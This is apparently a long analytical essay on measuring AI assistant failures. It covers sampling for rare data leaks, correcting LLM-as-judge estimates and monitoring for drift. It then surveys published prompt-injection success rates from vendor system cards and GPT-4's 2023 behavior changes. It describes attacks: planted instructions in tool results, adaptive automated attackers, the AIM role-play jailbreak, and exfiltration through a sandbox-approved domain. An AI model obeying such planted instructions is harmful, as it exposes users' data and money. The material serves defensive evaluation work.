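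Their warning concerns test sets of up to a few hundred questions. When failures are rare, the problem persists in much larger samples, because the formula needs a fair number of failures as well as conversations, and two failures are very few. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which give upper bounds of about 0.60% and 0.63% for two leaks in 1,000. They consider the interval from the exact method used above, Clopper–Pearson, wider than necessary. For a risk limit, the added caution seems worth some extra reviews.

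Standard software often returns a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For two leaks in 1,000 trials, the upper end of this interval is 0.72%, and a sample with no leaks would need 736 trials to meet the risk limit. The team can use either convention if it chooses before seeing the results.

A good assistant can easily fail a small test. If its true leak rate is 0.2%, it has only a 30% chance of passing a test that allows no leaks in 598 conversations. Allowing up to two leaks in 1,500 conversations raises that chance to 42%, and allowing up to six in 2,400 raises it to 79%.

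A sample can also fail to show compliance without showing a breach. In a sample of 1,500, the team would need 13 or more leaks to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 0.5%. Three to 12 leaks would be inconclusive. The insurer should decide beforehand how to respond to a result in that range, for instance by having the team read more conversations and restrict the assistant in the meantime. Otherwise people will argue about the response each month after seeing the result.

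### When another model does the checking

At five minutes each, 2,400 reviews take 200 hours a month. A second language model can reduce that time by reading the conversations and flagging the leaks, a practice called "LLM as a judge." At the NIST workshops, Rao and colleagues recorded a participant asking how to combine this with human annotation. The question matters because the second model also makes mistakes.

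Suppose the insurer's checker catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.5% of good conversations, and the true leak rate is 0.2%. Of 100,000 conversations, 200 contain leaks, and the checker flags 180 of them. It also flags 499 of the 99,800 good ones. That makes 679 flags, only about a quarter of which are real leaks. The flagged rate is 0.68%, so an assistant well within the limit appears to break it.

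Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For the insurer, it starts from the two sources of flags:

flag rate = catch rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

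true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.679% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%) = 0.2%

This checker's raw flag rate overstates the true leak rate when the true rate is below about 4.8%, because false flags outnumber missed leaks. At higher leak rates, it understates the true rate.

The correction works perfectly here only because the checker's error rates are known exactly. In practice the team estimates them from conversations that people have labelled by hand, and for rare failures the estimate has to be very precise. The same 679 flags would imply a true failure rate of 0.31% if the real false-flag rate were 0.4%, but only 0.09% if it were 0.6%. Measuring the false-flag rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 19,000 good conversations labelled by hand.

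Feng and colleagues build this uncertainty into the test. They first convert the limit on leaks into a limit on flags:

flag limit = false-flag rate + (catch rate − false-flag rate) × limit = 0.5% + 89.5% × 0.5% ≈ 0.95%

They then subtract an allowance for chance, so that the flag rate must fall below

L − 1.645 × √[ L(1 − L) ÷ N + r²c(1 − c) ÷ F + (1 − r)²f(1 − f) ÷ G ]

L is the flag limit, N the number of conversations the checker reads, r the limit on leaks, c the catch rate and f the false-flag rate. People have labelled F leaks and G good conversations. Suppose the checker reads all 100,000 conversations, F is 100 and G is 1,000. The threshold then drops from 0.95% to 0.58%, so the assistant fails with its 0.68%. Almost all of the allowance comes from uncertainty about the false-flag rate.

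Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when a checker beats using the hand-labelled sample alone, and the insurer's checker doesn't meet it. At a true rate of 0.2% and a catch rate of 90%, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one good conversation in 2,000, and it flags one in 200. The threshold is rough, because Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations lose precision when failures are rare. Still, when false flags outnumber correct ones by almost three to one, small errors in counting the false flags swamp the correct ones.

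A checker like this is more useful for sorting conversations than for counting leaks. Reviewers could read all 679 flagged conversations and confirm 180 leaks. The limit allows 500, so the assistant meets it if at most 320 of the 99,321 unflagged conversations contain leaks, a rate of 0.32%. By the same calculation as before, reading about 930 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and finding no leaks would show that the rate there is below 0.32%. This takes about 1,600 readings in total, and an assistant with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 83% of the time. The team doesn't need to know the checker's error rates, and it gets 180 confirmed leaks to investigate.

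If the team prefers the correction formula, it has to keep checking that the error rates still hold. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. Fiedler scores a judge by adding its accuracy on right answers to its accuracy on wrong ones and subtracting one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Comparing the two models with reused error rates gave the wrong ranking with high confidence.

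The insurer's checker would score about 0.9, far better than that. The danger still applies, because a vendor's update can change the assistant enough that the checker performs differently on it. Suppose the updated assistant paraphrases more, and the checker now catches 50% of leaks instead of 90%. If the true leak rate rose from 0.2% to 0.36% at the same time, the flag rate on the dashboard would stay at 0.68% even though leaks had nearly doubled.

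*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers some protection by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, within limits the tester sets on how bad the judge can be. Those limits have to hold for the current model, though, so the team would still need fresh human labels after an update.

### Detecting a rise

The insurer also wants to know if the rate goes up. Suppose it was 0.2% in March and the team wants to notice if it reaches 0.6% in April. The team must choose how often it is willing to raise a false alarm (5%) and how often it wants to catch a real rise of this size (80%). These choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, and the number of reviews needed in each month is

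n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [0.002 × 0.998 + 0.006 × 0.994] ÷ (0.006 − 0.002)² ≈ 3,100

That is twice the 1,500 reviews that showed compliance despite two leaks, because chance affects both months' samples. Detecting a smaller rise, from 0.2% to 0.4%, takes about 9,200 reviews a month.

If the team already knew the old rate precisely, it would need to sample only the new month. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, written for factories checking for defective products, gives about 1,200 reviews, or 1,450 with a correction for small numbers. Even these figures are optimistic, because NIST advises using the underlying approximation only when the sample is expected to contain at least five failures at the old rate, which at 0.2% means 2,500 reviews.

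A monthly comparison is also slow. At 0.6%, the assistant would reveal notes in about 600 conversations before the month's figures were complete. It is tempting to test every day instead, but each test carries its own risk of a false alarm. Over thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level, with nothing wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

A team that investigates a false alarm most months will probably start ignoring alarms. Tests that overlap can also produce frequent false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined the common practice of monitoring AI products by recomputing a 5% test on the most recent data each time a new observation arrives. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. In runs with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

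Factories have used control charts for this problem for decades. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* describes a chart with the normal average as its center line and limits on either side, usually at three standard deviations. A point outside the limits calls for an investigation. If the measurements follow a bell curve, three-standard-deviation limits produce about one false alarm in 370 points, according to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical process control.

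False alarms are more common than a bell curve would predict, because rare failures don't follow one. Suppose the team reviews 400 conversations a day. At a leak rate of 0.2%, it expects 0.8 leaks a day. The upper limit is 0.8 + 3 × √0.8 = 3.48, so four or more leaks in a day trigger an alarm. Using the same numbers, NIST finds a 0.9% chance of exceeding the limit by luck, which would give the insurer a false alarm about every 110 days. If the true rate rises to 0.6%, the chart has a 22% chance of catching the increase on any given day and takes four or five days on average to do so.

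That is much faster than a monthly test, but 400 reviews a day add up to 12,000 a month. With 100 reviews a day, two leaks in one day would set off the alarm. The team would get a false alarm about every 57 days and notice the rise after about eight days. This is probably the better choice for an insurer with a few reviewers.

### Looking as often as one likes

A control chart limits how often false alarms occur, but they continue for as long as the chart runs. Sometimes a team wants a stronger guarantee, especially for the claim that it has met its risk limit. The upper bounds calculated earlier don't provide one if the team keeps rechecking them as data arrives, because, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance.

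If the team recalculates its bound after every review and stops as soon as the assistant passes, it could stop at 598 reviews with no leaks, 947 with one, 1,258 with two or 1,549 with three. An assistant with a true leak rate of exactly 0.5% would pass at one of these points about 11% of the time, more than double the 5% the team intended.

A confidence sequence solves this. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a guaranteed probability, here 95%, that all of them contain the true value. The team can therefore check the results and stop testing whenever it likes.

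One way to get such a guarantee is to treat the test as a series of bets against the claim that the leak rate is 0.5% or more. The team starts with one imaginary dollar. After each clean conversation it multiplies its money by 0.998 ÷ 0.995, or about 1.003. After each leak it multiplies it by 0.002 ÷ 0.005, or 0.4. If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is

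0.995 × (0.998 ÷ 0.995) + 0.005 × 0.4 = 1

If the rate is higher, the team loses on average. By Ville's inequality, someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 times their starting amount, however long they play. So if the team reaches $20, it can report compliance with at most a 5% risk of error.

The figures 0.998 and 0.002 come from the team's guess that the true rate is 0.2%. A bad guess makes the test slower but doesn't invalidate it. If the team ran a similar bet against every possible rate, the rates it had not yet ruled out would form a confidence sequence.

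The flexibility costs extra reviews:

| Leaks found | Reviews needed if the team fixes the number in advance | Reviews needed if the team may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 947 | about 1,300 |
| 2 | 1,258 | about 1,610 |
| 3 | 1,549 | about 1,910 |

Confidence sequences can also raise alarms. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a monitor that keeps a lower bound on the system's average failure rate since deployment and sounds an alarm when that bound exceeds the original rate plus a tolerance. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tighten the bound by using many automatic labels alongside a few human ones, which correct the automatic labels' bias. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays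 below a level the team chooses.

An average over the whole period since deployment is slow to reflect the effect of a vendor update. Suppose the insurer's assistant leaked at 0.2% for ten months and an update then raised the rate to 0.6%. If the team reviewed the same number of conversations each month, the overall average would take another 30 months to reach 0.5%. The insurer would do better to restart the calculation every month and after every update it knows about.

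*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as detecting when a system changes, with a trade-off between false alarms and delay. It adds that after detecting a change, the team may have to suspend its old guarantees and rebuild them. The insurer would do this by labelling new conversations and measuring the checker again before relying on its flags.

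A change in the checker may also cause an alarm. If the checker is a hosted model, its vendor can change it without notice, and the flag rate will move even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of human-labelled examples, called anchors, and has the current checker score them again at regular intervals. Because the examples and labels stay the same, if the scores shift by more than chance would explain, the checker has changed. When the product's alarm and the anchors' alarm both go off within a set window, Li attributes the product's alarm to the checker.

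Li tested this by replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to diagnose because it also disturbed the main monitor, and the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Evidence from the anchors has to accumulate faster than evidence from the main monitor, or the method will attribute the change to the product first. Li used quality scores, which give some information on every item. The insurer's anchors would need to include many leaks, because ordinary conversations would reveal little about whether the checker still catches them.

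### What a good average can hide

All these calculations assume that leaks occur independently and at random across conversations. An attacker who chooses the wording deliberately breaks that assumption, but it can also fail without an attacker.

Leaks often share a cause. Suppose the 1,500 reviewed conversations came from 300 customers, five from each. If the assistant reveals a badly formatted note to a customer once, it will probably do so again the next time it opens the same file. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per customer and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,500 conversations count as 500 independent ones. Even with no leaks, the upper bound would be 0.6%, and the insurer could not report compliance.

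Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions grouped like this and found that the usual error bars were unreliable on small samples, even after a correction for grouping. They favor a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly. More simply, the insurer could review one conversation per customer, though it would then be measuring the share of customers affected.

The leaks may share a cause that lasted only a short time. If all 200 of the month's leaks happened during a two-hour fault, when the assistant handled about 280 conversations, the monthly rate would still be 0.2%, well within the limit. During those two hours, however, the assistant would have leaked in about seven out of ten conversations. A random sample of 1,500 from the month would contain about four conversations from the fault. The reviewers would probably find about three leaks, and they would learn more from the leaks'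 timestamps than from the rate.

The overall leak rate can also hide a much higher rate among a small group of customers. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations concern claims after a death, and the assistant leaks in 5% of them, or 100, because those files contain unusually long notes. If it leaks in 0.1% of the other 98,000, the total is 198 leaks, again about 0.2%. A bereaved customer then faces ten times the risk the insurer said it would accept, and a sample of 1,500 would include only about 30 such conversations.

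Li found the same problem in an experiment where quality declined in only one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when the more expensive judge scored 30% of the items. Separate tracking requires a sample from each group, so showing a rate below 0.5% in 20 groups would take about 12,000 clean reviews. The insurer would therefore have to choose the groups that matter most.

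Finally, every leak counts equally toward the limit, whether the leaked note records that a customer phoned twice or names the neighbor who reported the customer for fraud. The insurer might tolerate the first kind of leak in one conversation in 200 but want the second in fewer than one in a million. By the rule of three, showing that the second rate is that low would take three million conversations without such a leak. At 100,000 conversations a month, reviewers would have to read every conversation for two and a half years, and the assistant would have to stay the same throughout.

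No realistic amount of sampling can show that a hosted model meets such a limit. The insurer should keep notes that serious out of the assistant's reach, for example by storing informants' names in a system that the assistant's account cannot open. David C recommends this kind of restriction outside the model for prompt injection. An engineer can test it in an afternoon by logging in with the assistant's account and trying to read the names.

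## Published prompt-injection rates: what an average says about an attacker

The insurer in the worked example measured how often its assistant failed with ordinary customers. A team worried about prompt injection needs to know how often an assistant fails when someone is trying to make it fail. Measuring that takes skilled attackers and thousands of attempts. Some AI developers now do this and publish the results, usually in a system card, which describes their tests of a new model.

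Published rates have fallen quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic began a trial of a browser agent (a model that operates a web browser for its user) and reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By the following summer, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded against the company's Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios. The tests were different, so the two results suggest a downward trend but don't reliably measure its size.

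### What the developers measured

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) covers attacks on an agent that writes code, uses software tools, operates a computer through its screen or browses the web. An attack succeeds if the model follows the planted instruction.

The broadest test came from the security company Gray Swan, which had run public competitions in attacking AI agents. It selected 1,804 of the competitors' attacks that had worked on several models and arranged them in 37 scenarios. The attacks tried to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen tries, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between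 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

These results are more impressive because Gray Swan got them with Anthropic's special safeguards against prompt injection switched off, but nobody had designed the attacks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic leaves out models that the competitions targeted, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. It also warns that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

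Anthropic's other tests therefore used stronger attackers. For coding and computer use, the attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios later used to score it. For browsing, professional testers devised attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on newer models. Anthropic ran each test with and without safeguards. The safeguards for coding and computer use were probes that check what the model reads for planted instructions. For browsing, Anthropic used "auto mode," which adds a check that blocks dangerous actions.

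| Test of Fable 5.1 | Tries | Successful tries, safeguards off → on | Scenarios breached at least once, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 |
| Browsing, professional testers | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 |

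TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures for two kinds of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's standing instructions. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such failures. When malicious instructions were hidden in material the model read through a tool, the average attack success rate was 3.77%. This second rate is about 75 times the first and is the relevant one for an email assistant.

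Google measures whether a planted instruction can extract a user's private information from a conversation the attacker has never seen. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the attack has to work across many conversation histories, which is harder than provoking a generic bad response. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the company's work on adaptive attackers. SecurityWeek reports that in one email scenario, an attack that kept refining itself succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

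Each of these rates applies to one model, and developers replace models quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card. OpenAI and Google have since moved on to GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

### Why one model can have several rates

Gray Swan's two versions of Shade attacked the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate rose from 0.3% with the original version to 19.47% with the stronger one. Against Opus 5, it rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Both models used extended thinking, and the probes were off. A buyer who had seen only the original version's results would have thought both models fairly safe for coding.

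OpenAI found a similar gap between human and automated attackers. In a set of indirect prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, the automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% and human testers in 13%. The 13% reflects the time and tools those testers had, so it is a poor guide to what a better-equipped attacker could do.

The published rate also depends on which attacks are tested. The Decoder's report on Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic gives 4.8% for the same model in its September card. In between, it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and had begun testing with its fallback system switched on. The rise therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 got worse, though a customer tracking the rate from card to card could easily think it does.

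The fallback system further complicates the coding results. When Fable 5.1's filter detects a request related to hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests and followed the planted instruction in nearly nine out of ten of them. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and never followed the instruction.

The coding test does not show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter controlled which requests reached it, and the attacks that looked most like hacking probably went to the older model. In the browsing test, 8 of the 29 successful attacks did not come through a fallback. The coding test does show how much security depends on routing, one of the layers a vendor can change separately. A customer who ran these tests on "Fable 5.1" would mostly have been testing Opus 4.8, and a change to the filter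 could shift the result without anyone retraining either model.

Comparing vendors is harder still. VentureBeat summarized four vendors' disclosures from spring 2026. Anthropic used Gray Swan's benchmark, Shade and its own browser test, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Google split its safety reporting between two documents, and Meta, which releases open models, had no card for a closed one. Readers can learn almost nothing about which product is safer by comparing OpenAI's 3.77% with Anthropic's 0.1% or 56.87%. Gray Swan's benchmark does run the same attacks on every model, although Anthropic notes that rivals' public endpoints may include extra safeguards.

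### From one attempt to many

Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. If every attempt has the same 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

This comes to about 63% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300. Needing 300 attempts may not deter an attacker who can send email for almost nothing.

The assumption of independence matters because a tester could also find an average of 1% if one text in a hundred always worked and the others never did. An attacker who tried all hundred would be certain to find the one that works, and could then reuse it every time. The average could also be 1% because one company in a hundred has set up its assistant so badly that the attack always works there, while it never works on the other 99.

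| What produces the 1% average | Chance that 100 different texts breach one randomly chosen target | Success rate when the attacker repeats a text that has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1% chance | 63% | 1% |
| One text in 100 always works, on every target | 100% | 100%, on every target |
| One target in 100 always gives way | 1% | 100% on that target, 0% on the others |

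The published results fall somewhere between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten tries and 99% with a hundred. The first prediction is close, but the second is far too high. (It is a coincidence that 63% also appears in the 1% example.)

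A simple mixture fits much better. Suppose each try has a 7.5% chance of working in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%. An attacker then succeeds 4.7% of the time with one try, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Other mixtures would fit three numbers equally well, so this one is only an illustration. It shows how the average can overstate the danger in cases where no try works and understate it in the rest.

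The browsing test of Fable 5.1 has the same pattern. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, an average of 2.64%. If those successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, they would have been spread over about 26 of the 110 scenarios. Instead, they all occurred in 10 scenarios, where the attacks worked 29% of the time. No attack worked in the other 100. A company would want to know which group its own use resembles, and it can't learn that from the average.

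The stronger coding test shows most clearly that an average can hide how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Turning on the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but Shade still breached 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once, down from 38. The probes would therefore help greatly against an attacker who has only one attempt, but little against one who has 200.

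Most real attackers probably get fewer than 200 attempts. Anthropic calls its test deliberately permissive because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can rent the same model and practise on it privately, where the victim won't see the failures. Some attacks developed this way would fail against the victim because the practice copy lacks the victim's documents and settings, but others would still work, as the attacks devised against Opus 4.7 did when Anthropic tried them on newer models without safeguards.

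With safeguards, there were no breaches in 110 scenarios, but by the rule of three, the true rate in similar scenarios could still be nearly 3%. The result also covers only the attacks tested, which nobody had adapted to get past auto mode.

### Whether 99% is good enough

Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, is among the security engineers who consider a 99% block rate a failing grade. Most users will rarely see a crash in a program that fails on 1% of ordinary files, but attackers choose their inputs. They will look for the 1% of attacks that a filter misses and use only those. Software engineers also expect a real fix, such as parameterised queries for SQL injection, but the NCSC's David C doubts that language models will ever have one.

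On this view, an organization should assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and design its systems to limit the harm when it does. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the pessimistic case in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted in August: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

The reply is that security teams have always managed residual risk, the risk that remains after defenses are in place. NIST's example of a patching rule allows a critical flaw to stay open for 14 days. Companies don't dismiss their staff because 1% of them click on a fraudulent link. SecurityWeek makes this argument about Google's results, describing the realistic purpose of security as making attacks harder and more expensive. An attack that once worked almost every time and now works about half the time is a smaller problem, though still a serious one.

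OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) supports the comparison with staff. It reports that the most effective real attacks the company has seen increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through persuasion and false pretexts. If so, a filter that catches all malicious text may be as unattainable as an employee who is never deceived.

But the comparison is weak because agents running the same model are more likely than clerks to fail together. People differ, so a letter that fools one clerk will not fool all the others. A thousand companies may be using the same model, and Anthropic observes that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes would compromise every agent that summarizes it and falls for the attack. Differences in documents and settings will protect some of those agents.

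Published rates are useful even if the pessimists are right. They let a buyer ask a vendor for the same test on its next model, and they give the vendor a reason to improve. Models have also become more resistant to these attacks. Willison (2026) described an experiment in which people made 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant running Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and none succeeded. He wrote that this matched his impression that the labs' training was making such attacks much harder.

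By the rule of three, 6,000 failed attempts put the success rate below about 0.05%, if future attackers resemble the participants. The assistant also had explicit rules against revealing credentials or acting on commands in email, and it guarded only one secret in one setup. The result is good evidence that casual attackers will fail, but much weaker evidence about a criminal group with months to work on a target worth millions.

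The block rate a system needs depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. A 99% rate may be adequate if the worst an attacker can do is make the assistant write a silly summary. If one success could empty a bank account or expose every patient's records, 99% is far too low, as is any rate that developers can now demonstrate by testing.

### Frequency, success and harm

Both sides' arguments fit into the ordinary formula for expected loss:

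expected yearly loss = attacks per year × success rate × average harm per success

Suppose a company's email assistant receives 2,000 malicious emails a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $50,000 because the assistant can read contracts and send them anywhere. The expected loss is $1 million a year. The company could switch to a model with a 0.1% attack success rate. It could also restrict the assistant to the files each task needs and require a person's approval before it sends anything to a new outside address. Suppose these restrictions cut the average loss per successful attack to $1,000.

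| | 1% success rate | 0.1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, $50,000 per success | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Restricted access, $1,000 per success | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The published rates help estimate only one of the three terms. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figures measure the share of attempts that succeed in test environments, not the probability of a real breach. The company using the assistant has to estimate the number of attacks from its own logs, and the harm based on what the assistant can reach. Because the published rates are per attack, it also cannot compare them directly with a per-conversation limit like the insurer's.

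The table is based on the assumption that the three terms don't affect one another, which is doubtful. A lower success rate may discourage attackers who have to prepare each attempt by hand, so the number of attacks could fall as well. A text that works increases the number of attacks, because criminals copy it.

Copying also changes the spread of possible losses. Suppose that all 2,000 emails each year carry the same text, and that one text in a hundred always works. With full access, the average loss is still $1 million a year, but it now comes from losing $100 million in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others. (This assumes that each success does separate damage, unlike stealing the same contract twice.) The better model makes the disastrous year ten times rarer but no less costly, while restricting access reduces its cost to $2 million.

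This is the best argument for limiting access first. The success rate still matters, since a company that has restricted its assistant would still rather lose $2,000 a year than $20,000. Some harm also remains possible under any restriction that leaves the product useful. An assistant that drafts replies to customers has to read their letters, and an attacker may be able to use a letter to corrupt the draft even if the assistant can't send anything outside the company.

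Limits on access can also fail. VentureBeat reports that the security firm PromptArmor got Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to send out private data through an Anthropic web domain that the sandbox had approved. The attack worked even with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. EchoLeak extracted data in much the same way. But an engineer can find such a gap by checking the list of approved addresses, then close it and confirm that it is closed.

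Relying on users to catch the attack is less promising. Anthropic had advised people using Cowork to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, and Willison objected that this was unfair to users who are not programmers. A rule that the assistant cannot send anything to a new address without approval is easier for them, because they have to judge only one address at a time. The rule also applies whichever model answers, including when a filter routes the request to an older one.

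## GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025: vendor updates that changed behavior

A vendor's update meant to improve a hosted model can improve one behavior and worsen another, and the vendor's own tests may miss the decline. This happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025.

### GPT-4 from March to June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. Both models are obsolete, so the results don't describe current systems, but the method is still useful. OpenAI offered each version as a snapshot, which let the researchers send the same questions to both. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation.

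| Test (number of questions) | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered directly (100) | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| The same questions, with a jailbreak prompt | 78% → 31% | 100% → 96% |
| Prime or composite number, correct (1,000) | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers", correct (500) | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered (1,506) | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
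| Code that passes its tests as delivered (50) | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| The same code, with any surrounding text removed | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches, correct (7,405) | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
| US medical licensing exam, correct (340) | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles, correct (467) | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

A happy number eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. Lower figures are better in the top two rows because the models were supposed to refuse these questions, such as a request for ways to make money while breaking the law.

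The jailbreak was AIM, short for "always intelligent and Machiavellian," the most popular entry in a large online collection. The prompt sets up a story in which the model has to play a chatbot with no morals or filters. GPT-4 became much better at resisting it, though it still answered almost a third of the questions. AIM was so well known that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against it. If so, GPT-4 would have improved less against a less famous jailbreak.

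GPT-3.5 hardly changed under the jailbreak but answered six more of the plain questions in June than in March. A company using both models would have seen one become safer and the other slightly less safe over those three months.

The plain questions were also a poor guide to what an attacker could do. In March, GPT-3.5 answered all 100 questions with the jailbreak, although it had looked safer than GPT-4 on the plain questions, answering 2 while GPT-4 answered 21.

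GPT-4's refusals also changed. Its average response to a sensitive question shrank from 652 characters to 141. In the example Chen and colleagues give, a paragraph beginning "As an AI language model" became "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." A monitoring tool that counted refusals by searching for the old phrase could have reported fewer refusals when the model had begun to refuse more.

### Lost ability or changed habits

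The first version of the study got wide attention for its result on prime numbers. Confino (2023) reported that accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. Many people who already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse took this as proof.

Within days, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study had found changes only in the model's behavior, not in its capabilities. They distinguish capabilities, which a model acquires in its long and expensive initial training, from behavior, which the vendor regularly adjusts with cheaper fine-tuning. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that neither version of GPT-4 was really checking, since the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the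 June version almost always guessed "composite."

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and their revised figures fit this explanation well. The June version got 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes right, while the March version got about 70% of the composites and 97.6% of the primes right. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from their last digit. A model that recognized only those as composite and called everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, and the March version scored 84.0%. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but it means the score is not evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small factors, which would explain why the March version did so much worse on their test.

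The objection also holds for the code test. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks that chat windows use to display code, which made the answer invalid as a program. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, GPT-4's success rate was higher in June than in March.

The results on counting happy numbers, a test Chen and colleagues added after the first version of the paper, are harder to dismiss. Always giving the same count would have been right only about a third of the time, so the March version's 83.6% accuracy must reflect some calculation. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, which raised GPT-4's accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but by only 3.2 in June, because the June version did not follow it and gave only a number, nearly always 0 or 1. The June version may still have been able to do the calculation, but the usual step-by-step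 prompt no longer produced it.

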